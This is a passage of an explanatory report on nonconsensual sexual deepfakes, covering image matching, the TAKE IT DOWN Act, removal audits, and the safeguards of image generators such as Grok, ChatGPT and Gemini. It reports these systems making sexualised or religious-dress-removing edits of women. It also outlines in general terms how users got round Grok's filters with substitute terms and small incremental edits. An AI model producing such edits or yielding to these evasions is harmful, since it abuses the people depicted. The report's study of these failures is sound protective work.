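The new fake shows the same woman and may hurt her just as much, but the fingerprint doesn't record who is in the picture. Two unrelated photographs would differ, on average, in eight of the 16 squares.

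The platform can't solve this by tolerating more differences. If squares in unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, a tolerance of two squares would wrongly match about one unrelated picture in 480, and a tolerance of eight would match about 60 percent of them. Real systems use much longer fingerprints and make far fewer mistakes, but tolerating more differences still increases the number of wrong matches.

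Fingerprint matching catches some new versions. If a man nudifies the same photograph twice, the pose and background hardly change, so the two fingerprints may be close enough to match. It fails when he asks for a different pose or setting, which takes no more effort than making the first image.

The Act requires less than the technology can do. The captioned copy in the table is arguably not "identical" to the original, so a platform might not have to look for it. The FTC also recommends using hashes to stop a removed picture from being reposted, but the Act doesn't expressly require this.

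A more important difference between leaks and fakes is that a person usually has the photograph she fears will be leaked, so she can have it blocked in advance. Facebook's 2019 article describes an emergency option that let people give the company such a photograph so that nobody could share it on its platforms. StopNCII also accepts pictures that no one has posted yet. But nobody can fingerprint a fake before it exists, and a woman who hears that one is circulating may never get hold of a copy.

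Platforms would deal with new versions better if they tracked who is being targeted instead of individual files. Fontana and colleagues call for rapid removal and for ways to detect when users repeatedly target one individual. Facial recognition is one way to do this, but platforms would then collect biometric data on the people they are trying to protect. X might not need it for Grok's public edits, because users often make their requests under the woman's own posts, where the company could count them.

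### What happened when people reported images

Before the Act, someone who wanted a sexual image removed from X could report it as nonconsensual nudity or as copyright infringement. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both routes in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X, reported 25 under the nudity policy and 25 as copyright infringement, and waited three weeks. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What Does It Take to Get Non-Consensual Nudity Removed Online*, X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none in the nudity group during the three weeks.

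Chance can't explain a difference that large. However, the audit covers only one platform at one time, and with 25 reports, zero removals is still compatible with a true removal rate of up to about one in ten. The most likely explanation for the difference is that US copyright law shields a platform from damages over its users' infringements only if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. In 2024, X faced no comparable federal risk for ignoring a report of nonconsensual nudity.

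The audit describes the situation before the Act gave reports of intimate images their own legal backing. If the FTC counted each ignored request as one violation, ignoring 25 valid ones could cost a company about $1.3 million. That gives X a reason to behave differently, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters reviewed the reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. Reviewing forms shows whether a person can file a request, but not what the company does with it.

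Repeating the audit would also be harder today, because a valid request needs the signature of an identifiable person or her representative. Researchers could not submit a valid request for nudes of invented people, so they would need volunteers willing to have fake nudes of themselves posted on X, even if only for two days.

The reporting process also matters to the person who reports a picture, as well as whether the picture is removed. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, a study for a 2026 conference, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States about reporting intimate images that others had shared without their consent. They found that the platform where the abuse happens also controls the evidence and decides whether and when the picture comes down. Reporting caused the people they interviewed further harm.

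Thirteen interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and all of them took place before platforms had the new duty. The Act changes the third role most, since a platform that receives a valid request can no longer freely choose whether to remove the image. It does less to preserve evidence. A woman who gets a fake taken down quickly may lose the copy she wanted to show the police, although the tracking numbers the FTC recommends would at least let her and the police refer to the same image.

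### Why copyright is a poor substitute

The audit makes copyright look like the better route to removal, and for leaked selfies it sometimes was. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman can send a copyright notice when her ex-partner posts her selfie, but not when he posts a photo of her that he took himself.

With a synthetic image, her position depends on how somebody made it:

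- If he nudified a selfie, she owns the source photograph and can argue that he copied it.
- If he used a portrait by a friend or a wedding photographer, that person owns it, and she needs their help.
- If he put her face into a pornographic film, most of the footage belongs to the film's producer.
- If he typed only her name, there may be no photograph of hers that he copied.

A victim almost never owns the copyright in a fake of her. Under US law, a picture that a machine produced without human authorship has no copyright, so the fake may have no owner. X nevertheless removed all 25 AI-generated images in the copyright group, which suggests that it acted on the notices without checking ownership closely. A victim might get a fake removed the same way, but only by claiming a right she may not have.

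Copyright notices also take much longer to work elsewhere. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only 4 percent of the web addresses reported to hosts for nonconsensual intimate images were gone within 48 hours. For non-commercial images, the domains reported most often were smaller websites rather than large platforms. Qiwei and colleagues wanted a law with a short deadline that authorities could enforce against both. Congress has since set a deadline, but it is harder to enforce against a small site abroad.

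### Three forums, before and after

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened to the posting of sexual deepfakes after two events in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and MrDeepFakes shut down a week later. They tracked weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and on two pornographic sites, which they call A and B to avoid advertising them.

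They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section, they built a weighted mix of other sections on the same site, such as those for amateur or vintage pornography, chosen so that the mix closely matched the deepfake section before the events. The gap that opened between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the affected one, to see whether the deepfake gap was unusually large.

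| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | How unusual the change was |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | Largest of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | Largest of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 more | Largest of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |

Newly active contributors also increased, by about 111 a week on site A and 11 a week in site B's "AI-generated" section. Of 1,000 randomly sampled opening posts from the 4chan board, 86 percent were requests for synthetic sexual images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom users described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

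Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity around without reducing it. The data show that activity didn't fall on these three sites, but their claim that the law and the shutdown caused the rise is weaker. On site A the increase began in March, before either event, perhaps because a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell that month. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. With only ten sections to compare, its requests board would rank first by chance one time in ten. On site B, users choose the tags, so some may just have relabelled their posts.

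The choice of comparison is a bigger problem, because image generators were getting better and more popular throughout 2025, which would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in one for vintage pornography. That growth may explain part of the gap. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also counted posts and contributors without following individuals, so they can't show that anyone moved from MrDeepFakes to these sites.

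The study also isn't a test of removal, because its data end eight months before the removal duty began. What it does offer on that subject is a description of how each site treated requests:

- Site A had no removal process at all and, as far as the researchers could tell, ignored copyright notices. Its infrastructure appeared to be in Belize.
- Site B seemed to comply in general, and kept a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it had agreed not to host.
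- 4chan explained how to send both copyright and TAKE IT DOWN requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, so a request may arrive too late to matter.

A 48-hour removal rule could help with site B. It poses little threat to site A's operators unless US authorities can act against their domains or the companies that serve them. On 4chan, people who request a picture usually get it before anyone could report it, and they can save it.

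### Does fast removal take down too much?

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the legal scholar Miers (2025) accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". She worries that a process built for victims will also remove lawful speech.

The Act gives her good grounds. A platform risks a penalty of $53,088 if it wrongly leaves a picture up, but it is immune from claims if it wrongly removes one in good faith, provided that the circumstances made the picture look unlawful. The 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest its removal, whereas copyright law lets an uploader send a counter-notice. The removal section also sets no penalty for a false request. Someone could use it against a consenting performer's work, a news photograph or a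 rude cartoon of a politician, and a cautious platform would have good reason to delete the picture before checking. X's handling of the 25 copyright reports suggests that a company readily removes pictures when the law makes refusal risky.

Some limits in the Act reduce the danger of wrongful removals. Requests must include a signature and contact details, which makes anonymous mass reporting harder, though someone making a false report can invent both. Platforms have to comply "reasonably", and the FTC advises them to explain why a picture stays up, which implies that they will refuse some requests. The definition of an intimate image is narrow, so a platform can quickly reject a complaint about a picture of a clothed politician.

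McGlynn and Woods give a more basic reply, although they were writing about the EU's proposal. They argue that leaving the pictures up also restricts speech, because women who suffer or fear online abuse censor themselves and withdraw from public debate. They cite a survey in which more than half of the women questioned said they expressed their opinions less often because of digital violence. A count of wrongly deleted posts would not include what those women decided not to post.

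This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only removal harms free speech. It doesn't answer Miers's point about false requests, because a woman whose fake nude comes down within two days isn't helped by the lack of a penalty for lying. Congress could add a penalty, and let uploaders appeal after the picture is down, without making her wait any longer. The appeal process would have to keep her contact details from the uploader, who may be the man she is afraid of.

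There seem to be no public figures yet on how often people misuse the process by making false requests. Platforms could supply them by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they refuse and why, and how many removals they later reverse.

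## What must an image-generation service do that a hosting platform need not?

A service that generates images has to try to stop abusive ones before they exist, while a hosting platform mostly has to respond when someone reports one. This is because the 2017 definition counts creating a sexual image of someone without her consent as abuse in itself, so a company that makes pictures on request can take part in abuse before there is anything to remove.

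A generator also has more information than a host. When somebody uploads a nude image of a woman to a forum, the forum usually can't tell whether she agreed to it or whether it is real. A chatbot operator asked to edit a photograph has the original, the instruction and the result, so its software can check whether the edit undressed the woman in the photograph.

Arkansas's law and the part of the EU's agreed ban that covers general systems both depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions, so a single abusive image is not by itself a violation. What counts as reasonable depends on how well the available safeguards work.

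### Filtering the training data

The earliest safeguard is to keep sexual images out of a model's training data. Developers use a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to flag explicit images, which they then remove. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the image models released in September 2026, describes this kind of filtering and steps to reduce personal information in the data.

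What a model can draw depends on its training data. Ding and colleagues note that DeepNude, a nudification app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Filtering that data also keeps developers from copying leaked nudes, which researchers have found in general-purpose image collections.

But models trained on filtered data can still produce the images the filter was meant to prevent. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models generated sexual images of children after developers had filtered the data, probably because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model needs to have learned even less to produce an abusive image of a real adult. Her face comes from the user's photograph, so leaving her out of the training data doesn't protect her. Developers are also unlikely to remove every holiday picture, so the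 model will still be able to generate a bikini.

### Removing sexual content from a finished model

Developers can also change a model after training it. SafeGen, a 2024 method, is meant to remove a text-to-image model's internal representations of explicit pictures, according to Fontana and colleagues. In principle this is harder to evade than a list of banned words, because it doesn't depend on how the user phrases the request.

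It targets explicit pictures, so it does little about a picture of a politician in her underwear. It also lasts only until someone retrains the model, which people who modify open-weight models do routinely.

Commercial services seem to rely more on checks around the model than on a model that can't draw nudity. OpenAI tested its newer models on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. On the sexual prompts, the stronger model gave a harmless picture only 10 percent of the time, and the system blocked 89 percent. On the hate prompts, 88 percent of the results were harmless and 12 percent were blocked. The results show how much depends on the checks, but not what the model would have drawn without them, because the blocked share appears to include requests that the system refused before drawing anything.

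### Checking the request, the photograph and the result

OpenAI describes four checks:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. A second model, which handles both text and images, examines any picture the user has uploaded.
3. The same model considers the upload and the instruction together.
4. It examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The third check matters most for edits. An instruction to transfer an outfit from one picture to another can look harmless even when one picture shows a colleague and the other a fetish costume. Many of the Grok cases on X involved edits like this. The fourth check catches pictures that turn out more sexual than the request suggested. On a service that publishes its results, as Grok does on X, it is also the last chance to stop a picture before other people see it.

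In OpenAI's test, 0.52 percent of the sexual prompts got a forbidden picture past every check on the stronger model and 1.04 percent on the faster one, compared with 2.07 percent for the previous version. OpenAI reports that none of these differences is statistically significant, so they may not reflect a real improvement. The percentages would match one, two and four pictures getting through in a test of 193 prompts.

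The test also doesn't measure sexual pictures of real people separately. Its sexual category covers all kinds of sexual content, and OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category with religious satire, where about 1.5 to 1.6 percent got through. Because OpenAI wrote the prompts to be difficult, none of these rates shows how often the system fails in ordinary use.

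A stricter approach is to refuse photographs of people altogether. OpenAI restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person when it launched its video generator Sora 2, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*. By March 2026, a month before it closed Sora, OpenAI was letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had agreed (OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026)). A total ban blocks many harmless videos that people want to make, such as birthday videos, but software that can detect a person in a photograph can't determine whether that person agreed.

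### What a good detector gets wrong

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and 3 percent of them are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The service then stops 2,850 of the 3,000 abusive requests and lets 150 through. It also refuses 1,940 of the 97,000 innocent requests, so about two in five of the requests it refuses are innocent.

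These rates are realistic. About 3 percent of Fontana and colleagues' image conversations were abusive, and the model they used for screening wrongly flagged about 2.3 percent of the rest.

The results get much worse when abuse is rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

| Abusive share of 100,000 requests | Caught | Missed | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
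| 3% | 2,850 | 150 | 1,940 | 59% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 5% |

People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in a thousand were abusive (an illustrative guess) and each image came from one request, this detector would miss 200,000 abusive requests a week and flag about 80 million innocent ones, too many for any company to have people check.

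Adding a second detector of the same quality reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the two make mistakes independently. If the service refuses a request when either detector flags it, only seven or eight of the 3,000 abusive requests get through, but the number of innocent people refused roughly doubles to about 3,840. If the service refuses only requests that both detectors flag, it turns away about 39 innocent people but lets through nearly 300 abusive requests. Real detectors would tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous pictures, so the gain would be smaller.

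The two kinds of error do unequal harm. Someone whose request for a Halloween costume is refused loses a minute or two, while a woman may live with a fake nude for years. That is a good reason to tolerate many wrong refusals when screening for sexual edits of real people, but a much weaker reason to suspend accounts or call the police over a single flag.

Repeated attempts are another problem. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A service that judges each request in isolation lets them try as many times as they like.

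### Judging the whole conversation

Users often reach a sexual picture in small steps. A user might ask for a shorter hem, then thinner fabric, then another pose, and software that compares each picture only with the one before could approve every step. The software would do better to compare the newest picture with the original photograph and to check all of the user's requests so far.

Fontana and colleagues recommend checks of this kind before Grok posts anything. The checks would assess the original post, the request, any attached pictures and the result together. They warn that filters for explicit words or nudity would miss much of the abuse they found.

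The evidence that screening the whole conversation works is indirect. The study's screening model read whole conversations and missed few cases in a small test. Its human readers sometimes disagreed because a picture was missing or they had too little context, which suggests that context helps. But the study didn't compare a detector that sees the whole conversation with one that sees only the last request.

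Users can also start a new conversation or take a half-finished picture to another service. An operator can deal with new conversations by keeping track of each account's activity, including the requests it refuses. On X, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, a pattern that a company keeping count could hardly have missed. No single operator can deal with users who move a picture between services.

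### Marking pictures and keeping records

OpenAI uses C2PA metadata, an industry standard, to attach information about an image's origin to the file. It also uses SynthID, a Google DeepMind system, to hide a watermark in the image itself.

These marks could help a woman who has to prove that an image of her is fake, but they do less to reduce her humiliation. If her employer can run the file through a checker and learn that an AI model made it, she no longer has to find the original photograph.

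Critics quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* also call both methods ineffective at present, because people can easily remove the marks and platforms apply them inconsistently. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, forbids users to remove them, but that will not deter someone who is already breaking the rule against nudification. The absence of a mark therefore does not show whether an image is real, and people could even take it as a sign that a fake of a woman is real.

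Records that an image-generation company keeps are harder to tamper with. For Sora, OpenAI had internal search tools that could trace a video back to the product. A host can at best identify who uploaded a picture, whereas a generation service may have a record of who asked for it, when, and from which photograph. That record could matter a great deal to victims who would otherwise never find out who made the picture.

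A record useful to victims and police would need to include the account, the time, the request, and digital fingerprints of the source photograph and the generated image. Platforms already use such fingerprints to match copies, and storing them instead of the images would avoid creating an archive of fake nudes that someone could steal. Police might still want the image itself, so a service could keep it for a short time after a complaint. The usage rules of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI don't explain how a victim could obtain such a record.

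### Complaints from people who are not customers

The person harmed by a generated image is usually not the customer who requested it, so a complaint button inside the app is not enough. Google and xAI have both set up ways for depicted people to complain, and the two systems have nearly opposite strengths.

xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) lets people without an account use a web form and promises to remove a reported picture within 48 hours and tell them the outcome. It covers generated pictures and content in conversations as well as anything published, so it goes further than a narrow reading of the TAKE IT DOWN Act would require. But the instructions for reporting inside Grok begin with a link to the chat or the picture, which a woman won't have if somebody made the picture in private.

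Google asks for much more from the person complaining. She must be at least 18, sign in with a personal Google account, live somewhere Google offers selfie verification, and pass that check to show that she is the person in the picture. She also has to upload a copy of the picture, and she can't submit the form if Google's software classifies the picture as not made by Google's own AI. She has to request removal separately, and Google doesn't keep her informed about its investigation. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the person who made the picture.

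Google's route therefore deals with the person who made the picture and xAI's with the picture itself, and a victim would normally want both. The selfie check makes it harder for someone to complain about a picture of another person, but it also means that a woman whose face someone has just misused has to send a company more pictures of it. She shouldn't need an account to do that, and Google could verify a visitor without one.

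### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy all forbid sexual images of real people made without consent, but in different ways.

| | OpenAI, from November 2026 | Google, last changed December 2024 | SpaceXSI, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Bans "non-consensual intimate content" | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery, and pornography in general | Bans nudifying real people or altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context |
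| Whether consent makes a difference | Yes | Not for pornography | The policy makes no exception for it |
| Other uses of someone's likeness | Requires consent if the result could confuse people about what is authentic | Bans using personal data without the consent the law requires | Bans deceptive impersonation, defamation and showing someone in a false light |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Possible for education, documentary, science, art or public benefit | Testers with the company's permission |

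SpaceXSI's rule is the most specific and probably the easiest to apply to a bikini edit, since the picture only has to put the woman in a sexual context. Google's examples of sexually explicit content are material made for pornography or sexual gratification. They fit poorly when somebody makes the picture to humiliate a woman, although a separate rule against harassment would apply. None of the three policies defines "intimate".

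OpenAI's earlier guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025), was simpler. It told users not to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. That rule would cover every abusive edit described here, but it would also cover removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph. A rule that so many people break without thinking is hard to enforce against the few who make abusive edits.

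Public figures, by contrast, could fill in a form to stop the model from depicting them. According to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post in the newsletter reservoirsamples that describes the decision from OpenAI's side, the company did not want to judge who was important enough to deserve special treatment. Opting out makes sense for cartoons of politicians, but it would be wrong for sexual images, because someone who hasn't filled in a form hasn't agreed to anything.

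Written rules are also a poor guide to what a service will generate. Researchers have been able to measure Grok's failures because it posts in public, while ChatGPT and Gemini normally respond in private. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by WIRED that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

### What X and xAI restricted in 2026

xAI's first step was to charge for the feature. From 9 January, Grok told users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, while the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A subscription ties a request to a payment, which may deter some people, but it doesn't change which edits the software will carry out.

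On 14 January the company said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the measures applied to everyone on X, including subscribers. The block on edits was worldwide, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. But the company banned generating pictures of real people in a state of undress only where such pictures are illegal (SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026)). The same day, Elon Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

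The block was incomplete. Fontana and colleagues collected all of their 1,526 confirmed cases after it took effect, from the account it applied to. Only about 5 percent of the cases involved a request for swimwear, the example the company had named, while far more involved other revealing outfits. The filter may have stopped bikinis and missed other outfits, but nobody has sorted the early January requests in the same way, so the difference could also reflect what users wanted. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and found that users avoided the safeguards by using substitute terms. Lefkowitz also argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

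In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok's image tool, some stylised and some photorealistic, including pictures of US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner reached the preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had also seen no evidence that the new limits worked.

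Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's office, accuses the company of failing to prevent the images while promoting its products as safe. Virginia alleges that people could still make abusive images after the switch to paid access. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got round the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Both accounts can be true. People who want a nude image of someone who hasn't agreed to it will try to get round safeguards, so the safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts.

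Oregon's complaint comes closest to asserting a legal duty that begins before an image exists. Virginia's case rests on what the companies told the public, so a similar case might fail against a company that promised nothing. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $25,000 in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. Neither court has ruled on the claims yet.

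### Why open-weight models escape these controls

Most of these safeguards run on the company's computers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, there is no operator to read the request, check the photograph, inspect the resulting picture, keep a record or answer a complaint. Only the safeguards built into the model itself remain, and anyone who can train a model on new pictures can undo them. Ding and colleagues write that people are now modifying open-weight video generators in the same way as image models.

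The developer's last real chance to act is therefore before release. After that, control passes to the businesses that help people find, use or pay for the models, several of which appear on Ding and colleagues' map of 11 technologies:

- A site that hosts models can refuse any that reproduce a named person, which is easier to spot than abusive use. When Civitai did this, users re-uploaded thousands of the models elsewhere.
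- App stores can reject apps that advertise undressing people. This does nothing about websites, or about a general app that people misuse.
- Payment companies can cut off services that charge. Some of those services can switch to cryptocurrency, and a person running a free model at home pays nobody.

Ding and colleagues note that state attorneys general have written to payment companies and search engines about this. Pressure on these businesses should work best against commercial nudification sites, because those sites need customers and a way to charge them. People without technical skills also rely on these sites, so raising the sites' costs could prevent a lot of abuse, even if it doesn't stop people who are able and willing to run a model on their own computers.

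### What the category can't tell a service

The definition is based on consent, but it doesn't explain how a company can find out whether somebody consented. Asking the user is the easiest method and the weakest. Many nudification sites already require consent in their terms without checking it. Sora's consent declaration for uploaded photographs also relied on the user's word, although OpenAI combined it with stricter filters.

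Sora's "characters" feature was a better design because permission came from the depicted person. She recorded her own likeness, chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. She could also see every video that included her character, even other people's unpublished drafts, and delete or report it. This helped because victims of synthetic images often never learn of them. But the feature protected only people who had signed up, and only within Sora. It also had no way to detect whether a controlling partner had made someone record her likeness.

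A service that doesn't want to sell sexual images can avoid most of the problem by refusing sexual edits of every real person, whether or not they agree. SpaceXSI's written policy takes this approach. It prevents adults, including performers, from using the service to make such pictures of themselves, but they have other ways to get them. Musk's rule for imaginary adults brings back some of the difficulty, since the software then has to determine whether the person in a picture exists. Fontana and colleagues' human readers sometimes couldn't agree on that.

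The definition is no more precise about where "sexualised" begins. Fontana and colleagues left "intimate" to their readers' judgement and note that this may miss culturally specific forms of intimacy. A detector trained on such judgements will miss the same forms.

In October 2026, the Guardian asked chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, and ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini first refused to alter someone's appearance without their consent, then produced a picture of the woman without the hijab when asked to make her look more "western", according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Claude, which doesn't edit images, replied that it would not have removed the hijab.

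Both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress in an image. ChatGPT explained that this would expose her body, whereas a hijab is a head covering (SmarterArticles, *Unveiled by a Prompt*, 2026). Grok then offered a "less explicit version", which could have put her in underwear. She was not a real person, so the January block on X did not strictly apply, but the offer shows that refusing nudity alone achieves little.

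The Guardian ran the test because Julien Odoul, a far-right French member of parliament, had posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her hair and arms uncovered. It is not clear whether he made the picture himself or what software was used. McGlynn and Rackley would probably not have called it image-based sexual abuse, since they chose "sexual" over "intimate" to leave out pictures like this one. UNFPA's broader category covers it if the aim was to harass or objectify her.

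A service that follows the sexual definition will therefore allow an edit that some women would experience as being undressed. One that follows Gemini's first answer and requires consent for any change to a person's clothing will refuse many harmless requests. A narrower option is to refuse to remove religious dress from photographs of real people, because software can probably recognise a hijab, a turban or a habit more reliably than an intention to humiliate.
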